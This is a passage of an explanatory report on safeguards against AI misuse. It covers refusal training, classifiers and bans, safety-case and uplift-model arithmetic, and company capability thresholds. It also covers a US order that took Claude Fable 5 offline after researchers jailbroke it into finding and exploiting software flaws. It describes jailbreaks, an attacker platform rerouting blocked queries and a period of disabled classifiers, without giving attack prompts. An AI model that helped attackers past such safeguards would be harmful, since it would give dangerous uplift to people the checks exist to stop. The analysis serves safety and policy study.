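Refusals can also help a company find the people it needs to stop. In the chikungunya case, one blocked grant application led Anthropic to a platform with dozens of users. A block is useful because it picks out a few requests from an enormous number. Suppose that one query in a million comes from a dangerous person, and that a classifier blocks 90% of those queries and 0.05% of harmless ones, the false-alarm rate Anthropic measured for its newer classifiers. The share of blocked queries that are dangerous is then

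(0.9 × 0.000001) / (0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.0005 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0018,

or about one in 560. A reviewer who reads only blocked queries is about 1,800 times as likely to be looking at a dangerous one as a reviewer who picks at random. But more than 99% of the blocks are still false alarms, so a company needs other evidence before it bans anyone. For Anthropic, that evidence was the military institute.

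A company could get the same signal by silently flagging the query and letting the model answer, but then the user keeps the answer, as happened with the OpenAI bans. Refusing, however, warns the user. Once the chikungunya platform had learned which questions Claude would block, it sent them elsewhere, so Anthropic's classifiers no longer received them.

These cases provide less evidence about refusal training than about safeguards in general. A classifier made the block that exposed the platform, and Anthropic detected the espionage campaign because the attack was so sustained. No company in the cases above credited the model's own refusal with the discovery. Refusals could still have contributed by adding to the number of suspicious attempts, but the published accounts do not include that number.

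After the bans, the platform's operator was using Claude again within days and had new subscriptions under new identities within weeks. Without identity checks like those in Greenblatt's plan, catching an attacker may delay them only a few days.

### What the records leave out

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable it found, not as typical ones. In a separate study of hacking, it examined 832 accounts it had banned over a year, including only those with enough detail to analyse. Companies also have reasons to prefer cases in which their safeguards worked, although Anthropic's report includes several in which they did not.

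Missing cases bias the record in both directions. It omits people who gave up after a refusal and people who never asked because they expected a refusal or police attention, so misusers look more persistent than they are. It also omits people who succeeded without being noticed, which makes safeguards look too effective. These cases therefore can't be used to calculate what share of would-be attackers the safeguards stop.

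Even a company's view of its own model is incomplete. Some of the chikungunya platform's users reached Claude through business partners with zero data retention, so Anthropic did not keep their conversations. And no company can observe a model that someone has downloaded. One Chinese defence researcher in Anthropic's report was running a model on an internal network alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defences. Anthropic could see only the work that passed through Claude, and would have had no case to report if the researcher had used the downloaded model for everything.

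### Why there has been no catastrophe so far

As of early December 2026, nobody is known to have caused a mass-casualty catastrophe with the help of AI. One explanation is that safeguards have worked. Companies have blocked dangerous requests, moved some users to weaker models and banned others, and people with worse intentions may have given up without anyone noticing.

The other explanation is that few people attempt such attacks and that other obstacles stop those who do. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* argues that new methods are expensive and risky for terrorists, while familiar ones are reliable and deadly enough. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. In the 1990s and early 2000s, long before there were chatbots that could refuse to help, Al-Qaeda put considerable resources into chemical and biological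 weapons but never achieved a serious operational capability.

If attempts are rare, a few quiet years are weak evidence for either explanation. Suppose that two groups a year tried to use a model for mass killing and that each had a 10% chance of success. Over three years there would be six attempts, and the chance that all of them failed would be

0.9⁶ ≈ 53%,

even if the safeguards stopped nobody.

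The OpenAI case slightly favours the second explanation. Refusals failed, some people got accurate answers, and no catastrophe followed. Either these people did not intend one, they could not carry it out, or the bans interrupted them in time. Only the last would be a success for safeguards, specifically for monitoring rather than refusal training.

That inference applies to the models of 2025. Terrorists' preference for cheap and simple tools offers less protection if a chatbot, which is itself cheap and simple to use, makes difficult weapons easier to build. A shortage of expertise is one of the obstacles that have held so far, and it is the one that better models are most likely to remove.

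## Safety cases and risk estimates that allow for jailbreaks

Developers cannot tell from records of misuse what share of attackers the safeguards stop, so they have to estimate it. Step 4 of the argument is that refusals do not lower catastrophic risk, and step 5 is that a safety case must rest on inability. An explicit estimate is a good test of both steps because developers must state how many attackers there are, how long they persist and how much the model improves their chances.

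### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, explain four kinds of safety argument by comparing a dangerous AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet (inability), is in jail (control), or could steal it but never would (trustworthiness). The head of a security company might also vouch that the diamond is safe (deference). Deference would mean trusting one AI system's judgement of another, and Clymer and colleagues expect developers to need it only for much more powerful systems.

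Refusal training supports a trustworthiness argument, since the model could help but reliably refuses. Classifiers, monitoring and bans support a control argument, because they limit what people can get from the model even when it doesn't refuse. A safeguards argument normally combines the two, and the five-step argument is an objection only to the trustworthiness part.

An inability argument starts with a red team listing the ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe if it had no restrictions. The team then designs safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, trains the model to do them, and shows that it still fails. The developer also has to argue that attackers won't think of much better strategies than the red team did, and that new software around the model won't make it dangerous later. Because neither is certain, the developer should leave a margin of safety by showing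 that the model also fails at much easier versions of the tasks.

A jailbreak cannot undermine an inability argument, since the red team has already tested the model without restrictions. But the argument still depends on judgement, because the testers may have failed to bring out an ability the model has, or overlooked a way of using it.

Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. The 2024 paper rates them as potentially strong but says they scale poorly, because a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, also expect that developers will eventually be unable to rely on them. They warn that the alternatives lack well-established methods and a record of real-world use, and that developers will come to depend on these alternatives just as the stakes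 rise. That is a good reason to be wary of safeguards arguments, but the developer of a very capable model would still have no inability argument to use instead.

### What a safeguards argument has to establish

A year later, Clymer and colleagues, now including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, wrote out a safeguards argument for an imaginary developer. The developer's tests show that the model could give attackers meaningful help if it had no safeguards. The developer therefore argues that, with safeguards, the model adds less than a set amount of expected harm, for instance a number of deaths per year. The argument rests on five claims:

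1. The model can push the risk over the limit only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
2. Tests give a cautious estimate of that risk a month ahead.
3. The estimate is below the limit.
4. The developer will correct any problem within a month of noticing it.
5. The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is available.

Claim 1 narrows the threat to novices whose attempts last more than two weeks. Experts have to judge, from tests of the model's abilities, that no other kind of attacker or route could take the risk over the limit. If the model would also help trained scientists enough to exceed that limit, claim 1 is false, and good results against novices cannot make up for it.

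Claim 2 depends on how the developer sets up its tests. The harmful requests have to resemble what a real attacker would ask. The red team has to be better than a novice at breaking safeguards, and its members have to receive large payments for success and own no shares in the company. The team can buy jailbreaks on the black market, since a novice could, and it can start with the easiest requests, which a novice following a plan could not. The model also has to behave the same way in the tests as it does for the public.

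There is less evidence for claim 5. It consists mainly of the developer's own commitments and the judgement that nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards.

### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

Each member of the red team produces a curve showing how many harmful requests they got answered over time. Constant bans would interrupt the testers' work, so instead of banning them, the developer tells them when it would have done so and adds a time penalty. A separate team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

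The developer then feeds the curves into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. The expected harm per year is

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from a success. The function *p*(*t*) gives the chance that an attacker who spends time *t* will succeed, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates this harm for a world without the model and for a world with the safeguarded model. The difference is the harm the model adds.

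Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. If an attacker needs answers to *r* requests, would make *Q* of them per day without safeguards, and spends *E*(*r*) days evading the safeguards, then

*p*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* days).

For example, suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and can use five a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success. If 70% of attackers would keep going for 20 days but only 10% for 80 days, the safeguards reduce the number who get all 100 answers by six sevenths.

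Step 1 and most of step 3 hold in this calculation, since anyone who spends enough time gets the model's full help. Step 4 then depends on how long attackers will keep trying. Refusal training lowers the risk if it adds to the delay and some attackers give up because of it. It makes no difference if every attacker is willing to wait out the added delay, or if a universal jailbreak has cut the delay to almost nothing.

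Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, but think developers can choose cautious versions of them. One assumption is that the AI and its safeguards affect attackers only through the time they need. This leaves out the fear of arrest, so it probably makes safeguards look weaker than they are. Another is that attempts are independent, which is false when attackers share a jailbreak.

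### Why the forecast looks a month ahead

To account for shared jailbreaks, Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case. Novices start their attempts at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak removes all protection at once. Those partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the speed of an unrestricted user. Because an attempt takes a long time, the risk rises gradually. In the paper's example, it crosses the limit three months after the jailbreak appears, so a developer that reacts within one month does so well before the limit is reached.

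The developer therefore has to show that the risk would stay below the limit for the next month even if every safeguard failed at once. The month is an arbitrary placeholder for however long a particular company needs. This kind of safety case assumes that someone may find a universal jailbreak, so finding one does not refute it.

In return, the developer takes on duties that last as long as the model is available. Its red team keeps searching for jailbreaks for months after release and watches for any that others have posted or put up for sale. The developer adds new jailbreaks to the training data and updates the model and its classifiers every 24 hours. If the forecast is approaching the limit, the developer has to either strengthen the safeguards in time or restrict access to the model.

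Fixing jailbreaks in practice may take longer than experiments suggest. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which retraining a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took under an hour, though deploying one could take days. Anthropic predicted that effective universal jailbreaks would be public on no more than one day in every five to ten. In its first risk report, published in February 2026, Anthropic said it knew of none that had become public since May 2025, but it had learned of some privately, and fixing those had taken longer than it had hoped.

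The approach depends on attacks being slow. If a jailbreak lets someone cause great harm within days, a month is far too long, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open. Their method is therefore better suited to assessing the risk that someone builds a biological weapon than the risk from hacking.

### A worked example with 100 attackers

Invented numbers can show how much each part of the dispute matters. Suppose that 100 people a year try to make a weapon that would kill 100,000 people. Each has a 0.01% chance of success without AI and a 0.1% chance with the model's help. Without the model, the expected number of deaths per year is

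100 × 0.0001 × 100,000 = 1,000.

If all 100 use the model, the figure is 10,000, so the model adds 9,000. The table shows how this changes with the safeguards and the other models available.

| Situation | Attackers who get the model's help | Expected deaths added per year |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no safeguards | 100 | 9,000 |
| Safeguards keep out 90 attackers | 10 | 900 |
| Someone publishes a bypass | 100 | 9,000 |
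| Safeguards keep out 90 attackers, who use a weaker free model | 10 | 4,500 |

In the second row, each attacker the safeguards keep out reduces expected deaths by 90. If refusal training alone accounted for just two of those attackers, it would still prevent 180 expected deaths a year. So step 4 holds only if refusal training stops practically nobody, even when combined with monitoring and bans.

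But preventing nine tenths of the added deaths may not make the model safe. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year is 1.0% without the model, 9.5% with the unguarded model and 1.9% with the guarded one, so the guarded model adds about 0.9 percentage points. The 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. To keep the added risk that low, the safeguards would have to keep out 99 attackers in 100. Step 4 can therefore be false while something like step 5 is true of a particular model, because its safeguards prevent most of the harm but still leave too much.

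In the third row, a published bypass cancels the safeguards' entire benefit, but the loss depends on how long the bypass works. If the harm is proportional to time, a bypass that works for a month adds 675 expected deaths, and one that works all year adds 8,100. Assuming proportionality overstates the harm from a short bypass if attackers need months of continuous advice, and understates it if they can save up their questions and ask them all on the day the bypass appears.

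### When attackers can use another model

The last row of the table assumes that the 90 attackers whom the safeguards turned away switch to a freely available model, which raises their chance of success to 0.05%. Those 90 then add

90 × (0.0005 − 0.0001) × 100,000 = 3,600

expected deaths, and the ten who got past the safeguards add 900. The total of 4,500 is five times as high as before, though the safeguards work exactly as well.

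When attackers can switch to a free model, safeguards and the removal of dangerous abilities both become less valuable. If the developer had built a model with no dangerous abilities, all 100 attackers would use the free one and add 4,000 expected deaths. That would be 500 fewer expected deaths a year than with the safeguarded model, whereas without the free model the reduction would have been 900. If the free model were as good as the safeguarded one, neither approach would save anyone. The objection that attackers can go elsewhere therefore applies to capability limits on a single company's model as well as to safeguards.

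The argument that attackers could use another model instead is also an awkward excuse for a developer. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models without safeguards. Each can correctly say that withdrawing its model would save nobody, yet together the two models add 9,000 expected deaths. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic avoided this problem by comparing its models with the tools attackers had in 2023. The baseline excludes rival models released since then, so they can't make Anthropic's contribution look smaller.

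### Skilled and state-backed attackers

The worked example treats all attackers alike, but the ten who get past the safeguards may be the most able. Suppose ten of the 100 are trained scientists who each have a 1% chance of success without AI and a 2% chance with the model. The model doubles their chances and multiplies a novice's by ten. Without safeguards, it adds 10,000 expected deaths through the scientists and 8,100 through the 90 novices. If the safeguards stop all the novices and none of the scientists, they stop 90% of attackers but prevent only 45% of the added deaths.

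This weakness is serious in cases that cover only novices, and Anthropic's access rules show how hard it is to avoid. The company exempts some users from its biological classifiers so that scientists can do their work. In February 2026, it reported that one life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions and that a few hundred other users had them, not counting US government staff with security clearances. Anthropic vets the organisations and considers it unlikely, "though not implausible", that an attacker would exploit an exemption. A malicious expert inside a respectable laboratory is much harder to recognise than a novice who asks about pathogens.

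States are harder still to keep out. They can hire people to find jailbreaks, and they may be able to steal the model's weights, after which no classifier or ban applies. Anthropic says its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim.

Safeguards may still stop a good virologist who knows little about language models, because skill in biology does not bring skill in jailbreaking. Even a successful jailbreak may give little help to a state that already employs weapons experts, if the model only explains known methods. Inability arguments also become harder to make when the attackers are skilled, because a model that cannot guide a novice through the work may still save an expert months. To be sure that the model helped neither, a developer would have to remove much more of its knowledge.

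### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Developers use capability thresholds to decide which kind of argument a model needs. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that applied in May 2025 let the company deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the company had put the required protections in place. The first condition amounts to an inability argument.

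The relevant weapons threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The deployment protections cover misuse by customers, and the security protections cover theft of the weights.

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, and called the decision precautionary. It had not established that the model was over the threshold, but the model's test results had improved so much that the company could no longer confidently rule this out. Losing the inability argument was therefore enough to bring in safeguards. Anthropic read its standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and rejected the stricter reading that the safeguards had to be 100% effective.

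OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks soon after Anthropic published its first one in 2023. OpenAI's counterpart to the ASL-3 threshold is its "High" rating. It first applied that rating to biology in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, also as a precaution. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early warning for its weapons level.

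Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, as OpenAI was also doing in August 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a policy that separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because stronger models were available by the time it ended.

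Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- The lower one concerns known weapons and people with basic technical training. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that every developer show that its safeguards are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking".
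- The upper one concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19, made by a team with millions of dollars and recently trained scientists. Anthropic promises to extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses. It recommends that developers make even such a team unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably.

The words "reliably" and "sustainably" matter for step 5 because they let a developer meet the recommendation at the lower threshold with a model that people sometimes jailbreak, as long as nobody can depend on the jailbreak for a whole project. At the upper threshold, Anthropic promises much less than it recommends, and it says it cannot commit to the recommendations alone. The gap concerns skilled and well-funded attackers, against whom safeguards are weakest.

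### Invented inputs

Critics can object that all these estimates rest on numbers that nobody knows. If the model in the worked example raised an attacker's chance of success to 1% instead of 0.1%, it would add 99,000 expected deaths, eleven times as many as in the example. No data could settle which figure is right, and a company that wants to release a model has a motive to prefer the smaller one. Anthropic declined to give any figure in its 2025 safeguards report, saying that real-world statistics could not support one. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

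Unknown inputs are a much bigger obstacle to testing step 5 (whether the remaining risk is acceptable) than to testing step 4 (whether refusals reduce the risk). Whether a model stays below a fixed limit depends on every input, including the number of attackers and the size of the disaster. Neither of those two inputs affects the share of the added harm that safeguards prevent. In the simple version of the example, safeguards that keep out 90% of attackers prevent 90% of the added deaths, whether there are ten attackers or 1,000.

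Developers can also choose inputs that overstate the danger. Clymer and colleagues recommend this but warn that too much caution produces false alarms, which burden companies without making anyone safer. The 2024 paper recommends a different remedy, in which a competent outside group writes a "risk case" arguing that the model is dangerous, and regulators read it alongside the developer's safety case. The idea comes from an inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The inquiry found that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to overlook ways it could fail.

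An inability argument that avoids numbers is still uncertain, because it requires a judgement about how much help is too little to matter and how many people might use that help.

### Thresholds that move

A threshold restrains a company only if the company keeps it when a model reaches it. Anthropic has changed its policy at several convenient moments. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security requirements to exclude sophisticated insiders. On 26 May 2026, it rewrote the threshold for new weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers but now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts.

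Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the following month. It judged that the underlying model did not cross the new threshold, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, a description that sounds much like the old threshold.

Anthropic said it made the change because the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about. This reason has some merit, because a threshold that almost any useful biology model crosses would not pick out the dangerous ones. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, nevertheless worries that the new wording leaves out other ways a model could help. He expects leading companies to rewrite a threshold, or find a way around it, when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to treat a model as having crossed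 a threshold when it is obviously dangerous but technically below it. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never adopt strict ones, but thinks they should meet a much higher standard of evidence first, especially when a release depends on the change.

The 2026 policy contains some checks. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and an independent trust must approve the report containing that argument. The trust can also request an outside review of any risk report, though it did not request one for the August 2026 report.

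Moving thresholds are a weakness of company promises in general. A company under commercial pressure could lower the standard for showing that a model is unable to cause harm just as easily as it could lower the standard for safeguards, so relying on inability instead would not solve the problem.

### Failures shared by every layer

Developers like to describe safeguards as layers, each of which catches some of what the others miss. Suppose that refusals, classifiers and monitoring each let through one attack in ten. If they fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But the layers may have a weakness in common, for example because all three are language models and the same disguise fools them. If 1% of attacks exploit such a weakness, the share that gets through is

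0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 1.1%,

or eleven times as high. Adding a fourth layer of the same kind would barely help. This is probably the best objection to the safeguards argument, since a universal jailbreak is by definition a failure that many attackers can share.

Developers can reduce the risk of safeguards failing together by adding layers that work in different ways, such as identity checks or an informant who watches the black market. They can also use the simulated bypass, in which they assume that every safeguard against jailbreaks has failed at once and check whether they could still react in time. Shared weaknesses can also help developers. Anthropic found that many of the jailbreaks it knew about exploited overlapping weaknesses, so a fix for one may also stop others that nobody has reported.

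The clearest real case of a shared failure came from a software setting rather than a jailbreak. The Next Web reports, from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, that the company's blocking classifiers did not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on the platforms that outside contractors used to rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting, which was meant for internal use, had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic admits that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors that supplied the contractors.

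Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts, and its staff read the 62 high-risk ones that came neither from its own teams nor from deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company still raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also said it was now more likely that other such failures existed without its knowledge.

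The case bears on the claims that safeguards will stay in place and that the developer will correct problems within a month. The month begins only when someone notices the failure, which took eleven months in this case. The case also gives a modest reason to keep refusal training. Refusals are easier to jailbreak than classifiers, but they fail for different reasons. They are part of the model itself, so a setting that disconnects the classifiers does not remove them.

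## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak

A safety case like the one Clymer and colleagues wrote assumes that someone will eventually jailbreak the model, so it depends on whether the developer can react in time. In June 2026 the US government applied a stricter standard to Claude Fable 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

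Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Mythos 5 had lighter safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to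 Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On Friday 12 June, at about 1 p.m., the government told Anthropic to take both models down within 90 minutes, according to a source at the company, but Anthropic did not do so. Just after 5 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

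Two weeks of talks followed. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

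### The administration's reasons

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI "czar", gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to his account, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a trusted partner had broken the guardrails that separate the public model from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

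The case rests largely on Anthropic's own statements. The company had called its Mythos-class models too dangerous for general release and then released one with safeguards, so if the safeguards fail, the public has access to the dangerous model. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, also argues in *AISN #75* that if people can easily jailbreak Fable, it could pose the kind of foreseeable risk that would prompt a government to act against other technologies. This applies step 3 of the five-step argument to a real product.

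Officials told POLITICO that they had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof" (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). They had heard Amodei compare the dangers of AI to those of a nuclear bomb, and could not understand why he would leave a model with a known weakness online. One person familiar with the government's thinking blamed a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access.

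That complaint matters because a safeguards argument depends on the developer reacting quickly when someone finds a weakness. A company that dismisses reports undermines its own case. But the two sides disagree about what happened. A senior White House official said the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. A person close to the company said there was no begging or asking, only a deadline, with no details of the threat. Anthropic could hardly have fixed a weakness in 90 minutes without knowing what it was, though it could have switched the model off.

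Officials also had to explain why they had singled out one company. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House never raised this when the two discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. In March, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute.

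In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), he confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to. With so many possible motives, nobody outside the government can say how much the jailbreak influenced the decision.

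### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic said that the bypass was narrow and that the flaws it turned up were minor, simple and already known. When the company later tested other models on the same material, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws.

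This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because finding flaws that many models can find doesn't show whether the bypass also unlocks abilities that only Mythos has. The blogger Zvi proposed a better test in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. It would use unpatched software in which Mythos found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. One person would attack the software through Fable 5 with the reported technique, without knowing where the flaw is, and others would try with the two weaker models. If the person using Fable 5 did no better than the others, the bypass gave no uplift. Anthropic's published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, though the company says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.

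Anthropic's other main objection was that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would, if the same standard applied to everyone, "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". This is right if any jailbreak justifies a recall, because the UK AI Security Institute has jailbroken every system it has tested. It had broken Fable 5's final safeguards for single questions before the launch. But the official who spoke to Axios described a narrower standard, which applied only to models at or above the level of Mythos. That standard would have stopped one company in June 2026, and would stop the others as their models reached that level.

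In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

### Rushed launch, uninformed order

Few people outside the dispute had seen the evidence. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's report because Anthropic sent it to her, and believed she was the only outside expert who had. She called the order hasty and misguided in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She thought the researchers had got the model to do ordinary defensive work, and that any attempt to prevent this would make it worse at defence. Her prediction was partly right. Anthropic blocked the technique, but the new classifier interferes with more legitimate programming than before.

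Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". That defence partly conflicts with Anthropic's advertising, which says Mythos 5 has the strongest hacking abilities of any model. Most of the signatories had not read the report they were judging.

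Some critics of the order also had doubts about the launch. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whom Zvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, thought it was reasonable to argue that Anthropic had rushed, but much harder to argue that releasing Fable 5 was clearly wrong while releasing GPT-5.5 was clearly fine. Zvi also suspected a rush, citing the state of the classifiers and Anthropic's failure to foresee how users would react to being moved to a weaker model. Anthropic says it doubled the staff working on its cyber safeguards in the month before launch, which could be a sign of either care or haste.

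Brundage's main complaint was that nothing in the early reporting showed that the government's technical experts had taken part in the decision. Zvi wrote that he would have found the threat more credible if the head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had consulted his team and wanted restrictions. Later accounts only partly address this. A White House official said the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings. Kessler told Congress that assessing models was CAISI's job, but did not describe any finding about the bypass. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and consider them "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, CAISI's researchers think highly of safeguards that the government had judged inadequate, although strong safeguards can still have a serious weakness.

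Zvi considered the order unjustified but thought Anthropic should have complied with the first request anyway. He argued that taking a model down while the two sides work out the facts sets a useful precedent, because one day a company will insist that its model is safe and be badly wrong. The argument has force because outsiders cannot distinguish that case from a false alarm until they have checked the technical claims. But the precedent also lets the government take a product offline with an unexplained phone call, and Zvi worried about how this administration might use that power.

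### The terms on which the models returned

Press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan said that officials were insisting during the talks on guardrails that nobody could bypass. That demand would have been close to step 5 of the argument, that if no safeguard is perfect, only a model without the ability is acceptable. Security experts said that no known method makes a model immune to jailbreaks.

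The government at first acted as if a jailbreak voided the safety case, but it ended up accepting a patched safeguard and a promise of quicker cooperation. Anthropic blocked one jailbreak technique. It also agreed to hunt for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government when it sees malicious use, and to help write standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back with its abilities intact, and Anthropic repeated that making any model fully robust was probably impossible.

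Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back first, to a list of approved organisations. This suggests that officials cared more about who could use the capability than about whether the model would refuse.

The recall cannot show whether acting on jailbreaks reduces harm, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with Fable 5 during the about 18 days it was offline. The other models that could reproduce Amazon's results stayed available throughout. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an essay in Transformer by a supporter of AI oversight, concluded that the shutdown had not improved safety. That is probably right for the reported technique, but the shutdown fully protected against any universal jailbreak of Fable 5 that somebody might have found in that time, since an attacker can't prompt a model that is switched off.

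Safety cases like the one Clymer and colleagues describe rely on the developer being able to restrict access if the risk approaches the limit. Anthropic showed that a developer can do this quickly. A model deployed to hundreds of millions of people was unavailable about nine hours after the government's call. It took longer to agree on whether the jailbreak was serious.

### A scale for grading jailbreaks

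Anthropic responded with a proposed standard for judging severity, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Anthropic published in draft after Fable 5 returned, has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

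- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, which include other AI models.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort, and how little skill with language models, someone who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
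- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that took specialists months and remains confidential gets zero.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise this level but not lower it. They might raise it, for instance, if a jailbreak is narrow but has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software.

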